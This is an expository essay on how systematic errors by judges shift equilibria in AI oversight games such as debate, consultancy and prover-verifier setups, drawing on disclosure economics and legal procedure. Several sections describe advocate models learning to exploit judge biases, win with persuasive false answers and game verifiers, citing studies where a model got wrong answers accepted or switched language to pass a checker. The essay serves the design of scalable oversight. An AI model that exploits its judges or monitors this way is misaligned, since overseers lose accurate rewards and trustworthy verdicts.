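# How systematic judge errors shift the equilibria of oversight games

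## Judges that err in predictable ways, and what their errors do to a game

An oversight game rewards one or more advocates according to the verdict of a judge who knows less than they do. A jury trial is roughly such a game, because the lawyers know the case better than the jurors. A sale is similar when only the seller has examined the goods and the buyer has to decide what to believe. In AI research, the advocates are usually language models, the judge is a person or a weaker model, and the verdict is the reward used to train the advocates. Designers like this arrangement because people can often check an argument they could not have found themselves.

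Some of a judge's mistakes are random and would probably disappear if the judge saw the same case again. Systematic errors recur whenever the judge sees the same kind of input. Advocates whose reward depends on the verdict have a reason to look for such inputs, and if some of them are false answers, the strategy with the highest reward may be to give a false answer that persuades the judge.

### The players and three kinds of game

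A designer picks a question, a judge, and a rule that turns verdicts into rewards. The advocates know the true answer, or can find it far more easily than the judge can. They choose what to say, the judge reads it and decides, and the rule sets their rewards. Only the judge's decision connects the designer's goal of getting a true answer to each advocate's goal of having its answer accepted.

In a debate, two advocates with opposed rewards argue before one judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both agents see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge names a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. Nobody has to lie, since the agents choose their own answers and may both choose the same one. The proposal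 rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which its authors treat as an empirical matter, to settle for each kind of question. In the proposer–critic form, one advocate answers and the other attacks the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, pay the proposer r, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic 1 − r. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

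In consultancy, a single advocate argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge has to get at the truth alone, sometimes by asking questions. Researchers use it as the baseline that debate has to beat, and training one model against a judge has the same structure. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) sorted the mistakes of human judges by cause and found that 52% of those in consultancies involved a judge who, with no opponent to help, could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

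In a prover–verifier game, provers write solutions and a weaker verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Some versions include a sneaky prover, which is rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts and so gives the verifier hard examples. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used such games to train provers to write reasoning legible to a small verifier, which is a different goal from reaching true conclusions.

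### Equilibrium, and whether the judge is a player

A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation the game can reach. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every Nash equilibrium has the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. Kovařík and Carey (2019) build on this fact in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, where they grade a debate design by how far the winning answer lies from the truth when both debaters play optimally, taking the worst case by default.

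A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do. If honesty is dominant, an advocate does not need to guess the opponent's plan. This is a stronger guarantee than honesty in equilibrium, where telling the truth may be best only because the opponent is expected to play well.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the others see it and choose their best replies. The leader chooses the commitment with those replies in mind. The outcome can differ greatly from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose an advocate gains 1 from a lie that the judge doesn't check, loses 1 from a lie that the judge checks, and gets 0 for the truth. The judge loses 0.1 by checking and 1 by accepting a lie. If both move at once, every equilibrium involves some lying, because the judge would stop checking an advocate who was always honest,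 and the advocate would then gain by lying. In equilibrium, the judge checks half the time and the advocate lies 10% of the time. If the judge can instead commit in advance to checking slightly more than half the time, lying has a negative expected payoff and the advocate stops. The judge's expected loss falls from 0.1 to about 0.05.

Whether the judge is a player depends on the training. A frozen judge, one that is not updated while the advocates learn, is part of the rules. Kovařík and Carey recommend this view, treating the judge as a parameter that determines the legal moves and their payoffs, so changing the judge changes the game. The designer who selects a frozen judge acts as the leader, and training searches for the advocates' best reply. But commitment helps a leader only if the strategy is good, and a frozen judge with a systematic error commits the designer to accepting the same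 falsehood repeatedly.

A co-trained judge, one that learns during training from what the advocates produce, is a player with its own reward, usually for correct verdicts. Its errors can change as it learns, so an exploit that works now may fail after the next update, and a different one may start to work. Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts requires some outside source of correct labels, because its own verdicts can't be used to identify which of them were wrong.

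### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge accepts 90% of true answers. Of the false answers, 99 in 100 are ordinary, and the judge accepts 5% of those. The remaining 1 in 100 have some feature that fools this judge, who accepts 99% of them. The judge therefore accepts 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.99, or about 5.9%, of all false answers and rejects about 94.1%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on true and on false answers, is about 92%.

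A trained advocate chooses its false answers rather than drawing them at random. If it can find the rare kind that the judge usually accepts, it earns 0.99 by lying and 0.90 by telling the truth. It then stops telling ordinary lies, so the judge's score on them no longer matters. Testing may also miss the problem, because a tester who draws 100 false answers at random has a 37% chance of drawing none of the rare kind.

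Averages are enough in one well-understood case. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. The direction of training then depends on the sign of Youden's index J, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, with noise only slowing the process, and take over if J is negative. In their experiments on Python tasks with injected noise, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J. The invented judge above has J = 0.84, well above zero, so on this theory wrong answers would die out.

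The theory fails for that judge because the judge's errors depend on something the advocate controls. Rad and colleagues describe training as a kind of natural selection among types of answer, and a crude model based on this idea shows how the failure unfolds. The model starts with 80% true answers, 19.8% ordinary false ones and 0.2% of the rare kind. Each round multiplies every type's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

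| Round | True answers | Ordinary false answers | Rare false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 99.7% | almost none | 0.3% |
| 63 | about 50% | none | about 50% |
| 100 | about 3% | none | about 97% |

In the first few rounds, ordinary lies vanish and accuracy climbs to nearly 100%, so anyone who stopped measuring at round 10 would report a success. But the ratio of rare lies to true answers grows by 10% every round. The average reward rises throughout, yet J, measured on what the advocate says by the end, is 0.90 − 0.99 = −0.09.

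Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition for the turn. Write p for the share of answers that a fixed verifier accepts, and q for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). With dots for rates of change, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

p·q̇ > (1 − q)·ṗ > 0.

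The left side is the loss in correctness as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the middle term is the gain from more acceptance overall. Moya and colleagues also prove that one cannot tell from the training record which is larger. The record of prompts, answers, verdicts and model probabilities would be exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct, so an alarm based only on that record must go off equally often in both cases.

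Experiments support the distinction between how often a judge errs and how much harm its errors do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's error random if, given whether the answer is right, it does not depend on the question or the answer's wording, and systematic if it does. They trained small language models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer within some distance of the correct one, above or below. They then used a checker that wrongly accepted answers on only one side. The second checker made fewer errors at the outset, but the models trained on it ended up worse. The researchers planted these errors by hand in an easy task, so the result shows that a lower error rate can go with a worse outcome, but not how often that happens with natural checkers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed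 58 studies of verifier error and concluded that harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the trained model can find the error and reproduce it. Their evidence is less varied than 58 studies might suggest, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

For a single advocate the condition is short. Let a(m) be the probability that the judge accepts an argument m, and c(m) what the argument costs the advocate, in effort or in expected penalties. Lying pays when

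max over false m of [a(m) − c(m)] > max over true m of [a(m) − c(m)].

Both sides are maxima, so only the most persuasive argument on each side matters. As above, a rare false argument can make the game fail. But a judge who rejects many true arguments may do little damage, as long as the advocate can find one the judge accepts. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Training slowed, and one of the models learned to answer in Chinese.

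Penalties can restore honesty even if the judge becomes no more accurate. In the invented example, lying is worth 0.09 more than telling the truth, so a 5% chance of an audit that exposes the lie and takes away 2 units is just enough to deter it. The effort needed to find the judge's errors can also deter lying. A weak advocate may never find the rare 1%, so a judge that is adequate for one generation of advocates can be useless for the next.

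### Two advocates and one bias

Adding an opponent changes the incentive to make a false argument, because the argument must now persuade the judge despite a reply. How much this helps depends on the kind of error the judge makes.

A truth-independent error is a bias towards features that either side can display whether or not it is right. The standard example is length. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that its language-model judges favoured longer arguments even when the shorter ones were better, and that they also favoured answers because of their position on the page.

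The direction of a truth-correlated error depends on which answer is true, so on some questions the false side starts with an advantage. Irving and colleagues worried about this kind of error, which they called belief bias. If one agent opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may have no argument that works. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 29% of the judges' mistakes in debates involved a dishonest debater who appealed to the judge's false intuition.

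A small model, offered purely as an illustration, separates the two. Let the log-odds that the judge sides with the true answer (the logarithm of the probability of a correct verdict divided by the probability of a wrong one) be

s + b(x_true − x_false).

Here s is the pull of the content once both sides have argued. It is positive if the judge leans towards the truth and negative if the judge leans away from it. The strength of the truth-independent bias is b, and each x, between 0 and 1, is how fully that side uses it. With s = 1 and b = 2, the true side wins this often:

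| | False side ignores the bias | False side uses it fully |
|---|---|---|
| **True side ignores the bias** | 73% | 27% |
| **True side uses it fully** | 95% | 73% |

Full use is a dominant strategy for both sides, because the true side does better in the lower row whichever column the false side picks, and the false side does better in the right-hand column whichever row the true side picks. Both therefore pad their arguments to the limit, the two bias terms cancel, and the truth wins 73% of the time, the same as with no bias. An honest debater who refuses on principle to pad wins only 27% of the time against an opponent who pads. The model leaves out a likely effect of padding, since two padded arguments may be harder to follow than two short ones, which would reduce s.

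When s = −1, opposition still cancels the bias but not the error from s, so the truth wins 27% of the time.

Suppose the debaters choose their answers, as in the original proposal, and split the reward evenly if they give the same one. The sign of s alone then determines which answer they settle on, while its size determines how much reward a debater loses by deviating. At s = 1, a debater facing a liar gets 73% of the reward on average by telling the truth and 50% by joining the lie. Against an honest opponent, telling the truth gets 50% and lying gets 27%. Truth is therefore dominant, even though this judge would be wrong in more than a quarter of the debates between a truth-teller and a liar. At s = −1 these comparisons reverse, so lying is dominant, and both debaters give the same wrong answer without either objecting.

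### What more votes can do

Taking a majority vote of several judges reduces the effect of random noise but strengthens the effect of a shared bias. Irving and colleagues list a majority vote of randomly chosen judges first among their possible answers to belief bias. In the model, when the judges lean toward the truth (s = 1), nine votes with independent noise raise its chance of winning from 73% to about 93%. When they lean equally strongly against it (s = −1), nine votes lower that chance from 27% to about 7%. If the judges lean the right way on 80% of questions and the wrong way on 20%, with the same strengths, one vote is right 64% of the time and a majority of nine is right 76% of the time. More votes cannot raise this above 80%.

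Different judges help to the extent that they lean differently. Language models seem not to differ enough. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

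independent votes. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2, and at that correlation no panel, however large, would get beyond about 2.6. Majority voting reached 72.0% accuracy, against roughly 94% if the judges had erred independently and 71.8% for the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a different panel of ten at about 3.5 independent votes.

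All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, though we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. Nobody in that experiment was trying to mislead the panel. An advocate rewarded by the panel's verdict would have an incentive to steer towards items like those 51, because it would win a unanimous vote on them. Sampling one judge repeatedly offers even less protection than a panel. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight samples of the same frozen judge for each reward, and their lone advocate still learned to get wrong answers accepted.

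A single wrong verdict does not show whether the judge erred randomly or systematically. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on a test of logical reasoning in which the strongest judge model chose the wrong side. Eleven of the failures came from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. If the judge's errors were random, a few more votes would correct those verdicts. If the judge reliably fails to follow that kind of step, then s is negative there and a correct refutation does not help. The proof protocols for debate need to limit how common such questions are, for instance by assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all questions.

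### When the bias does not cancel

The bias cancels out only if both sides can use it equally. The false side gains b times the difbetween the most bias it can use and the most the true side can use, and it wins more often than not once that gain exceeds s. With s = 1 and b = 2, the two sides have even chances if the false side can use the full permitted amount and the true side only half of it.

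Unequal roles are one source of such a gap. A proposer has to produce a solution, while a critic only has to cast doubt on it and can use all its space to do so. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, critics without a word limit won nearly every debate by writing more. The gap then puts the proposer's answer at a disadvantage, whether it is true or false.

Speaking order is another source of predictable error. In Kovařík and Carey's simplified debates, where the debaters take turns revealing facts, whoever moves second always has at least a slight edge, because that debater can respond to the first one's choice. Suppose that speaking last adds d to a side's log-odds of winning. With s = 1 and d = 1.5, the truthful side wins 92% of debates when it speaks last and 38% when it speaks first. Choosing the order by coin toss brings the average to 65%. Randomising the order keeps the average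 above one half for any d as long as s is positive, but it does not correct a negative s.

The hardest case is a bias that only one side can use. A dishonest advocate can make a false story as simple and confident as they like, while an honest one may have to include complications. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one-sided use in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases: anchoring on early information, overlooking fallacies, or being swayed by jargon or by length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The statistical model is close to the one above, with the log-odds of a verdict depending on which side had the manipulated speeches. The manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95%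 interval 2.9 to 14.2), but none of the four biases had a statistically significant effect alone. From an even starting point, a shift of that size corresponds to b of about 0.35, which would reduce the truthful side's chance of winning to about 50% if it would otherwise win 59% of the time.

That figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one language-model judge. No debate had both sides using the same bias, so whether the biases cancel remains untested. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, the reverse of the advantage in Kovařík and Carey's model. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories themselves may explain the difference. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time,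 compared with 63% for everyone else. If noticing a manipulation weakens it, an opponent who cannot use a bias could still reduce b by pointing it out. But people who already doubted a speech may simply have been readier to call it manipulative.

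## Sellers who may withhold but not lie

If the rules of an oversight game forbid false statements, an advocate can mislead the judge only by leaving things out, and the judge has to decide what an omission means. Economists call this a disclosure game, and their usual example is a seller choosing what to tell a buyer about a product.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a single seller whose claims anyone can check after the sale at no cost. The seller of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs one ounce or at least half an ounce, or may stay silent, but may not say that it weighs two ounces. Grossman ruled out lies partly because he wanted to know what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against fraud. He also argued that when checking is free, honest sellers will guarantee their claims, so buyers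 can treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. This argument covers a claim such as "ten oranges in the box" but not a claim that the product will make the buyer happy, which no third party can easily verify.

### Why silence gives a bad product away

A product comes in five equally common grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The seller knows the grade and can either prove it for free or stay silent. The buyer pays a price equal to the grade they expect, so the seller wants the buyer to expect as high a grade as possible.

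If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average grade, 3, so sellers of grades 4 and 5 would do better by proving their grade. Buyers would then infer that a silent seller has grade 1, 2 or 3, and lower their guess to 2. Sellers of grade 3 would now gain by proving their grade, which would lower the guess to 1.5. Sellers of grade 2 would then gain by doing the same. Buyers would guess that any seller still silent has grade 1, and a seller of that grade would get the same price with or without proof. Economists call this process unraveling.

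Vague statements do not help the seller either. In Grossman's example, a box holds up to 100 apples and the seller says it contains at least six. A rational buyer concludes it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the statement, so the seller can do no better than tell the whole truth.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a short proof of a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one. The salesman can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium the buyer's estimate of quality is never below what full disclosure would produce. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so any that were too high would have to be offset by others that were too low. Since none are too low, every estimate must equal the one full disclosure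 would produce.

The proof assumes that the buyer takes reports into account. Milgrom pointed out that the game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore makes only uninformative ones. He excluded it by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, including reports that nobody makes in equilibrium. But nothing guarantees that a frozen judge will respond sensibly to evidence it has rarely seen.

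### When some buyers take silence at face value

Now let a share *n* of buyers be naive. They believe any proof they see, but when the seller is silent they guess 3, the average of all five grades. The other buyers know which grades the seller withholds and guess the average of those. The seller cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart.

Suppose only grade 1 stays silent. The average price of a silent product is then

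3*n* + 1(1 − *n*) = 1 + 2*n*.

A seller of grade 2 can get 2 by proving the grade or 1 + 2*n* by staying silent, so the seller gains nothing from silence as long as *n* ≤ 1/2.

Suppose instead that grades 1 and 2 both stay silent. Sophisticated buyers guess 1.5, and the average price is

3*n* + 1.5(1 − *n*) = 1.5 + 1.5*n*.

This is at least 2 when *n* ≥ 1/3. Grade 3 still prefers to disclose, since the price stays below 3 unless every buyer is naive. The two conditions overlap:

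| Share of naive buyers | Grades that stay silent |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Either 1 alone, or 1 and 2 |
| Above 1/2 | 1 and 2 |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what people expect. At *n* = 0.4, silence is worth 1.8 if sophisticated buyers think only sellers of grade 1 hide, and 2.1 if they think sellers of grade 2 hide too. Sellers of grade 2 get 2 by disclosing, so they disclose in the first case and hide in the second, and either belief is self-fulfilling. (A third equilibrium, in which sellers of grade 2 hide with probability 1/*n* − 2, is unstable because if slightly more of them hide, hiding becomes profitable for all of them.) Two markets with the same buyers could therefore disclose different amounts, and a small rise in naivety could move one of them from the better equilibrium to the worse.

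Naive buyers overpay for products whose grade is not disclosed, by 0.4 of a grade per purchase on average when only grade 1 sellers withhold it and by 0.6 when grade 2 sellers do too. Sophisticated buyers do not overpay on average, but they are worse off once grade 2 sellers withhold, because they can no longer tell grade 2 from grade 1. If all buyers were rational, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a ban on fraud. When some buyers are naive, it would protect them directly and give sophisticated buyers better information.

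The naive guess undervalues grades 4 and 5 as much as it overvalues grades 1 and 2. Sellers of good products escape the error by showing proof, so only the errors that favour bad products remain. If all buyers guess the same number *g* when a seller is silent, every seller whose product is graded below *g* withholds the grade. A guess of 1.9 is therefore fairly harmless because it protects only sellers of grade 1, while a guess of 2.1 also protects sellers of grade 2. A single frozen judge that always guesses 3 corresponds to *n* = 1.

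The cut-offs at one third and one half come from using five grades. If quality can take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and naive buyers guess 1/2, then every seller with quality below *n*/(1 + *n*) stays silent. With 10% of buyers naive (*n* = 0.1), about 9% of sellers stay silent, and with half of them naive, a third do. Any share of naive buyers above zero keeps some sellers silent, though a small share does little damage.

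Naive buyers fare worse still when sellers can make vague statements. If there are again five grades, and a naive buyer who hears "at least *k*" guesses the middle of the range, (*k* + 5)/2, then a seller of grade 2 who says "at least 2" gets 3.5 from naive buyers, compared with 3 for silence. Every seller does best by naming their true grade as the minimum, so a sophisticated buyer who hears "at least 2" knows that the grade is exactly 2. Sophisticated buyers now learn every seller's grade, whatever the share of naive buyers, while naive buyers overpay by one grade on average. A wider choice of statements can therefore help careful judges and hurt careless ones, even though every statement is true.

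### How people read silence

In the laboratory, unraveling is incomplete. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple game in which a sender with private information chose what to reveal and a receiver had to act on it, and asked both sides what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of silence.

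This is roughly what the model with naive buyers predicts. The senders' accurate beliefs matter most here, because they suggest that senders understood receivers would be too generous and took advantage of it, rather than withholding by mistake or out of reluctance to give bad news. The senders were ordinary participants in an experiment, so an advocate probably doesn't need to be especially clever to find the receivers' error.

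Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion without repeated feedback, and the five-grade example suggests why feedback should matter. Suppose all buyers start by guessing that a silent product is grade 3, and sellers of grades 1 and 2 stay silent. If buyers later learn the true grades of the silent products they bought, they see an average of 1.5. Once they adopt that as their guess, sellers of grade 2 start to disclose. The remaining silent products are then all grade 1, and a second correction lowers the guess to 1.

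But feedback of this kind, like the training of a co-trained judge, needs an outside source of correct answers. Grossman focused on buyers with no past or future dealings with the seller, because the seller has the strongest incentive to mislead them. His result depends on those buyers reasoning correctly the first time, and many of the laboratory receivers failed to do so.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

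Unraveling also stops if the seller may have nothing to show. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested treating how much the seller knows as random and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea.

The five-grade example gives a simple version. Let all buyers be rational, and let the seller lack proof with probability *u*, whatever the grade. If only grade 1 hides its proof, buyers who meet silence expect a grade of

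(1 + 14*u*)/(1 + 4*u*),

which exceeds 2 once *u* is above 1/6. Beyond that point, sellers of grade 2 hide their proof too. With *u* = 0.3, a silent product fetches about 2.3, so sellers of bad products gain from the uncertainty and a seller of grade 5 who happens to lack proof loses more than half the product's value. The buyers make no systematic error in this case. They would make one if they kept assuming the worst, because they would then undervalue every honest seller who had nothing to show.

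A buyer's limited attention creates a related problem. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. For example, suppose quality is the average of ten independent scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer reads only one. The salesman reports the highest, which averages about 0.91, so a buyer who takes it as typical will estimate quality at 0.91 on average, when the true average is 0.5. A buyer who allows for the selection multiplies the reported score by 0.55 and is right on average, but still cannot tell a product with one excellent score from a product with ten.

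### A rival who wants the opposite verdict

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issue and what the parties want. A single seller then reveals everything, as in Grossman's model. When the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition does not generally bring out all the facts, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

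The five-grade example shows why opposition can make up for naivety. Suppose every buyer is naive and guesses 3 when nobody shows proof. With only the seller present, buyers overvalue grades 1 and 2. Now suppose there is also a rival who knows the grade, can prove it, and wants the buyer's guess to be as low as possible. The seller reveals grades 4 and 5, and the rival reveals grades 1 and 2. If neither reveals anything, the grade is 3, which is what the buyer guesses.

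The result also holds for guesses other than 3. If the buyer's guess is too high, the rival gains by proving the true grade, and if it is too low, the seller does. More generally, the judge reaches the right decision if, for every wrong decision, some party prefers the right one and can prove the facts that lead to it. When two advocates have exactly opposed rewards, one of them prefers the right decision to any given wrong one, unless both are indifferent, but that advocate must still be able to prove the facts. The judge does not need to know what either advocate wants or infer anything from silence.

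Several assumptions carry the result, and it weakens in different ways without them.

- **Enough opposition.** Suppose the second party wants the guess to be as close as possible to 2.2. If the grade is 1, a naive guess of 3 is only 0.8 away from that target, while the truth is 1.2 away, so the second party stays silent. So does the seller, and the buyer overpays by two grades.
- **Well-informed parties.** Suppose the rival has proof only with probability *v*. A seller of grade 1 or 2 loses nothing by staying silent, since the worst outcome is that the rival reveals the true grade, which would have set the price anyway. The rival prevents a share *v* of the errors but doesn't make the seller any more honest. In the version with some sophisticated buyers, the thresholds at one third and one half do not move. To change the seller's behaviour, the designer has to penalise sellers whose rivals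 expose what they left out.
- **Cheap proof.** If showing proof costs 1.5, neither side will pay to correct an error of one grade. Some proofs are also expensive for the judge to follow. Grossman's example is a doctor who would have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers.
- **A judge who reads proof correctly.** Suppose the buyer always mistakes proof of grade 2 for proof of grade 4. A seller of grade 2 will happily show it, and the rival has no better evidence to offer. Nobody has lied, yet the buyer reaches the wrong answer with full disclosure.

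Opposition therefore corrects errors in what the judge assumes before seeing the evidence, but not errors in how the judge interprets the evidence. That distinction also matters when debaters can present only true evidence, since the judge may still see only part of what they know.

### What is left when statements can be false

Frechette (2017) classifies games between an informed sender and a receiver by whether messages are verifiable and whether the sender can commit to a strategy in advance. If the sender cannot commit, verifiable messages produce a disclosure game and unverifiable ones produce what economists call cheap talk.

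In the five-grade example, buyers learn nothing about the grade under cheap talk, because every seller claims grade 5 when lying carries no penalty. Sophisticated buyers ignore the claim and guess 3, while buyers who believe it pay 5 for everything. Adding the rival does not help, because the rival always claims grade 1, so the buyer hears the same two claims whatever the true grade is. The incentives are as opposed as before, so opposition alone cannot have produced the Milgrom–Roberts result, which also depended on only the true grade being provable.

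Most real evidence falls between these cases, since people can forge it but do not always get away with it. Suppose a forged certificate of grade 5 fools the buyer with probability *a*. If it fails, the seller gets the price of the true grade *k* minus a fine *f*. When buyers otherwise trust certificates, forging pays if

*a* > *f*/(*f* + 5 − *k*).

With a fine of 4, a seller of grade 1 will forge if *a*, the success rate of the seller's most convincing forgery, is above 50%, while a seller of grade 4 will forge only if *a* is above 80%. With no fine, any chance of success is enough. The disclosure results can therefore hold even if the ban on lying is imperfect, but the tolerable error rate depends on the penalty, and the seller with the worst product is the hardest to deter.

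A rival who can expose forgeries makes them less likely to succeed, but may also invent objections to genuine certificates. If the rival always objects, what the buyer learns depends on how much more often true objections are convincing than false ones. If true objections convince the buyer 90% of the time and false ones 60%, a convincing objection multiplies the odds that the certificate is forged by only 1.5. If both convince the buyer equally often, the buyer learns nothing from the rival.

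A seller can sometimes guarantee a result when nobody can verify the claim itself. Grossman's second model concerns products whose quality is too costly to describe or check. Buyers can't check how well a car was built, for example, but everyone can see whether it breaks down. The buyer dislikes risk and so values a full warranty. If the seller offers less, the buyer infers that the seller is trying to profit from hidden defects and refuses to buy at that price. Sellers of every quality therefore offer full warranties, which protect the buyer against breakdowns but don't show which cars are better built.

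Sanchirico extends the idea of protection without knowledge in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*. In his model of regulation, a person's fine depends on the evidence they present, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how they behaved. He concludes that finding the truth has no direct role in deterrence, and that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice even when it is available.

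Suppose a document costs 1 to produce for someone who followed the rules and 3 for someone who broke them and must fake it. If presenting it reduces the fine by 2, only those who followed the rules produce it, and following the rules is worth 1 more than breaking them. If it reduces the fine by 4, everyone produces it, so the judge can no longer use it to tell who broke the rules. But those who followed the rules now gain 3 and the others gain 1, so following the rules is worth 2 more. A regulator who cares only about conduct would prefer the larger reduction, while a designer who needs the verdict to be correct would have to choose the smaller one.

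## Opposing lawyers or an investigating judge

The seller in a disclosure game already holds the proof. In a lawsuit someone has to go and look for it, and rules of procedure settle who. Under the adversarial procedure of common-law countries, the two parties search for evidence and choose what to present, and a judge or jury who has investigated nothing picks the winner. Under the inquisitorial procedure of civil-law countries, the judge examines the witnesses, decides whether to question the parties and calls in experts. Real courts mix the two, but the pure forms make clear games:

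| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers evidence | Each party, for its own side | The judge |
| What the gatherer wants | A favourable verdict | A correct verdict, or just a salary |
| What the judge sees | Whatever the parties choose to show | Whatever the judge finds |
| Who decides | A judge or jury | The same judge |

An adversarial trial is a debate. A purely inquisitorial one is not consultancy, because it has no advocate at all.

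### Who loses when nobody proves anything

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates with one who listens to two opposed parties. The parties cannot lie, but either may have no evidence, so the arbitrator cannot tell whether a silent party is hiding something or has nothing to show. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

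In a simplified version, suppose the plaintiff is in the right in half of all cases. The plaintiff can prove the truth 90% of the time and the defendant 30% of the time, while an investigating arbitrator would find it 60% of the time, the average of the two. The arbitrator has to guess in the other 40% of cases and gets half of those wrong, for an error rate of 20%.

The parties show proof only when it helps them. If neither shows any, the arbitrator should rule against the plaintiff, because a plaintiff in the right would nearly always have had proof. The arbitrator then errs only when a deserving plaintiff lacks proof, which happens in 5% of all cases.

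An arbitrator who puts the burden of proof on the wrong party, ruling against the defendant whenever nobody proves anything, has an error rate of 35%, compared with the investigator's 20%. Tossing a coin in those cases gives exactly 20%. So in this version, having two advocates helps only if the judge knows which of them is more likely to hold proof. If both can prove the truth 60% of the time, neither is more likely to hold proof, and the two procedures have the same error rate.

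In a 1996 draft of the paper, Shin traced the result to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. This isn't true of the arbitrator's information. In the example, with the defendant at 60%, raising the plaintiff from 50% to 60% leaves the error rate unchanged, while raising the plaintiff from 60% to 70% cuts it from 20% to 15%. For the investigating arbitrator, every ten-point increase cuts the error rate by five points.

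The comparison somewhat favors advocates, because it gives the arbitrator only the average of what the parties know. When each party can prove the truth 60% of the time, at least one of them can do so in 84% of cases, but a party in the wrong withholds its proof. An investigator who found everything that either party could find would err in only 8% of cases, against 20% for an arbitrator who relies on the parties. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, weighs this loss against the effort put into searching. Advocates search harder than a judge would, and the judge learns something from their silences, but the inquisitorial system is more accurate when the communication problem is bad enough.

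Presenting evidence can also cost money. In Emons and Fluet (2016), *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, both parties know the truth and can pay to prove it, and the judge can sometimes do better by refusing to hear one of them. Suppose the true damages lie between 0 and 100, with 50 the most likely figure and the probability falling at a constant rate to zero at both ends. Either party can prove the true figure at a cost of 10. If the judge is willing to hear both, neither presents proof when the figure is between 40 and 60, and the judge awards 50. This happens in 36% of cases, because figures near 50 are the most likely.

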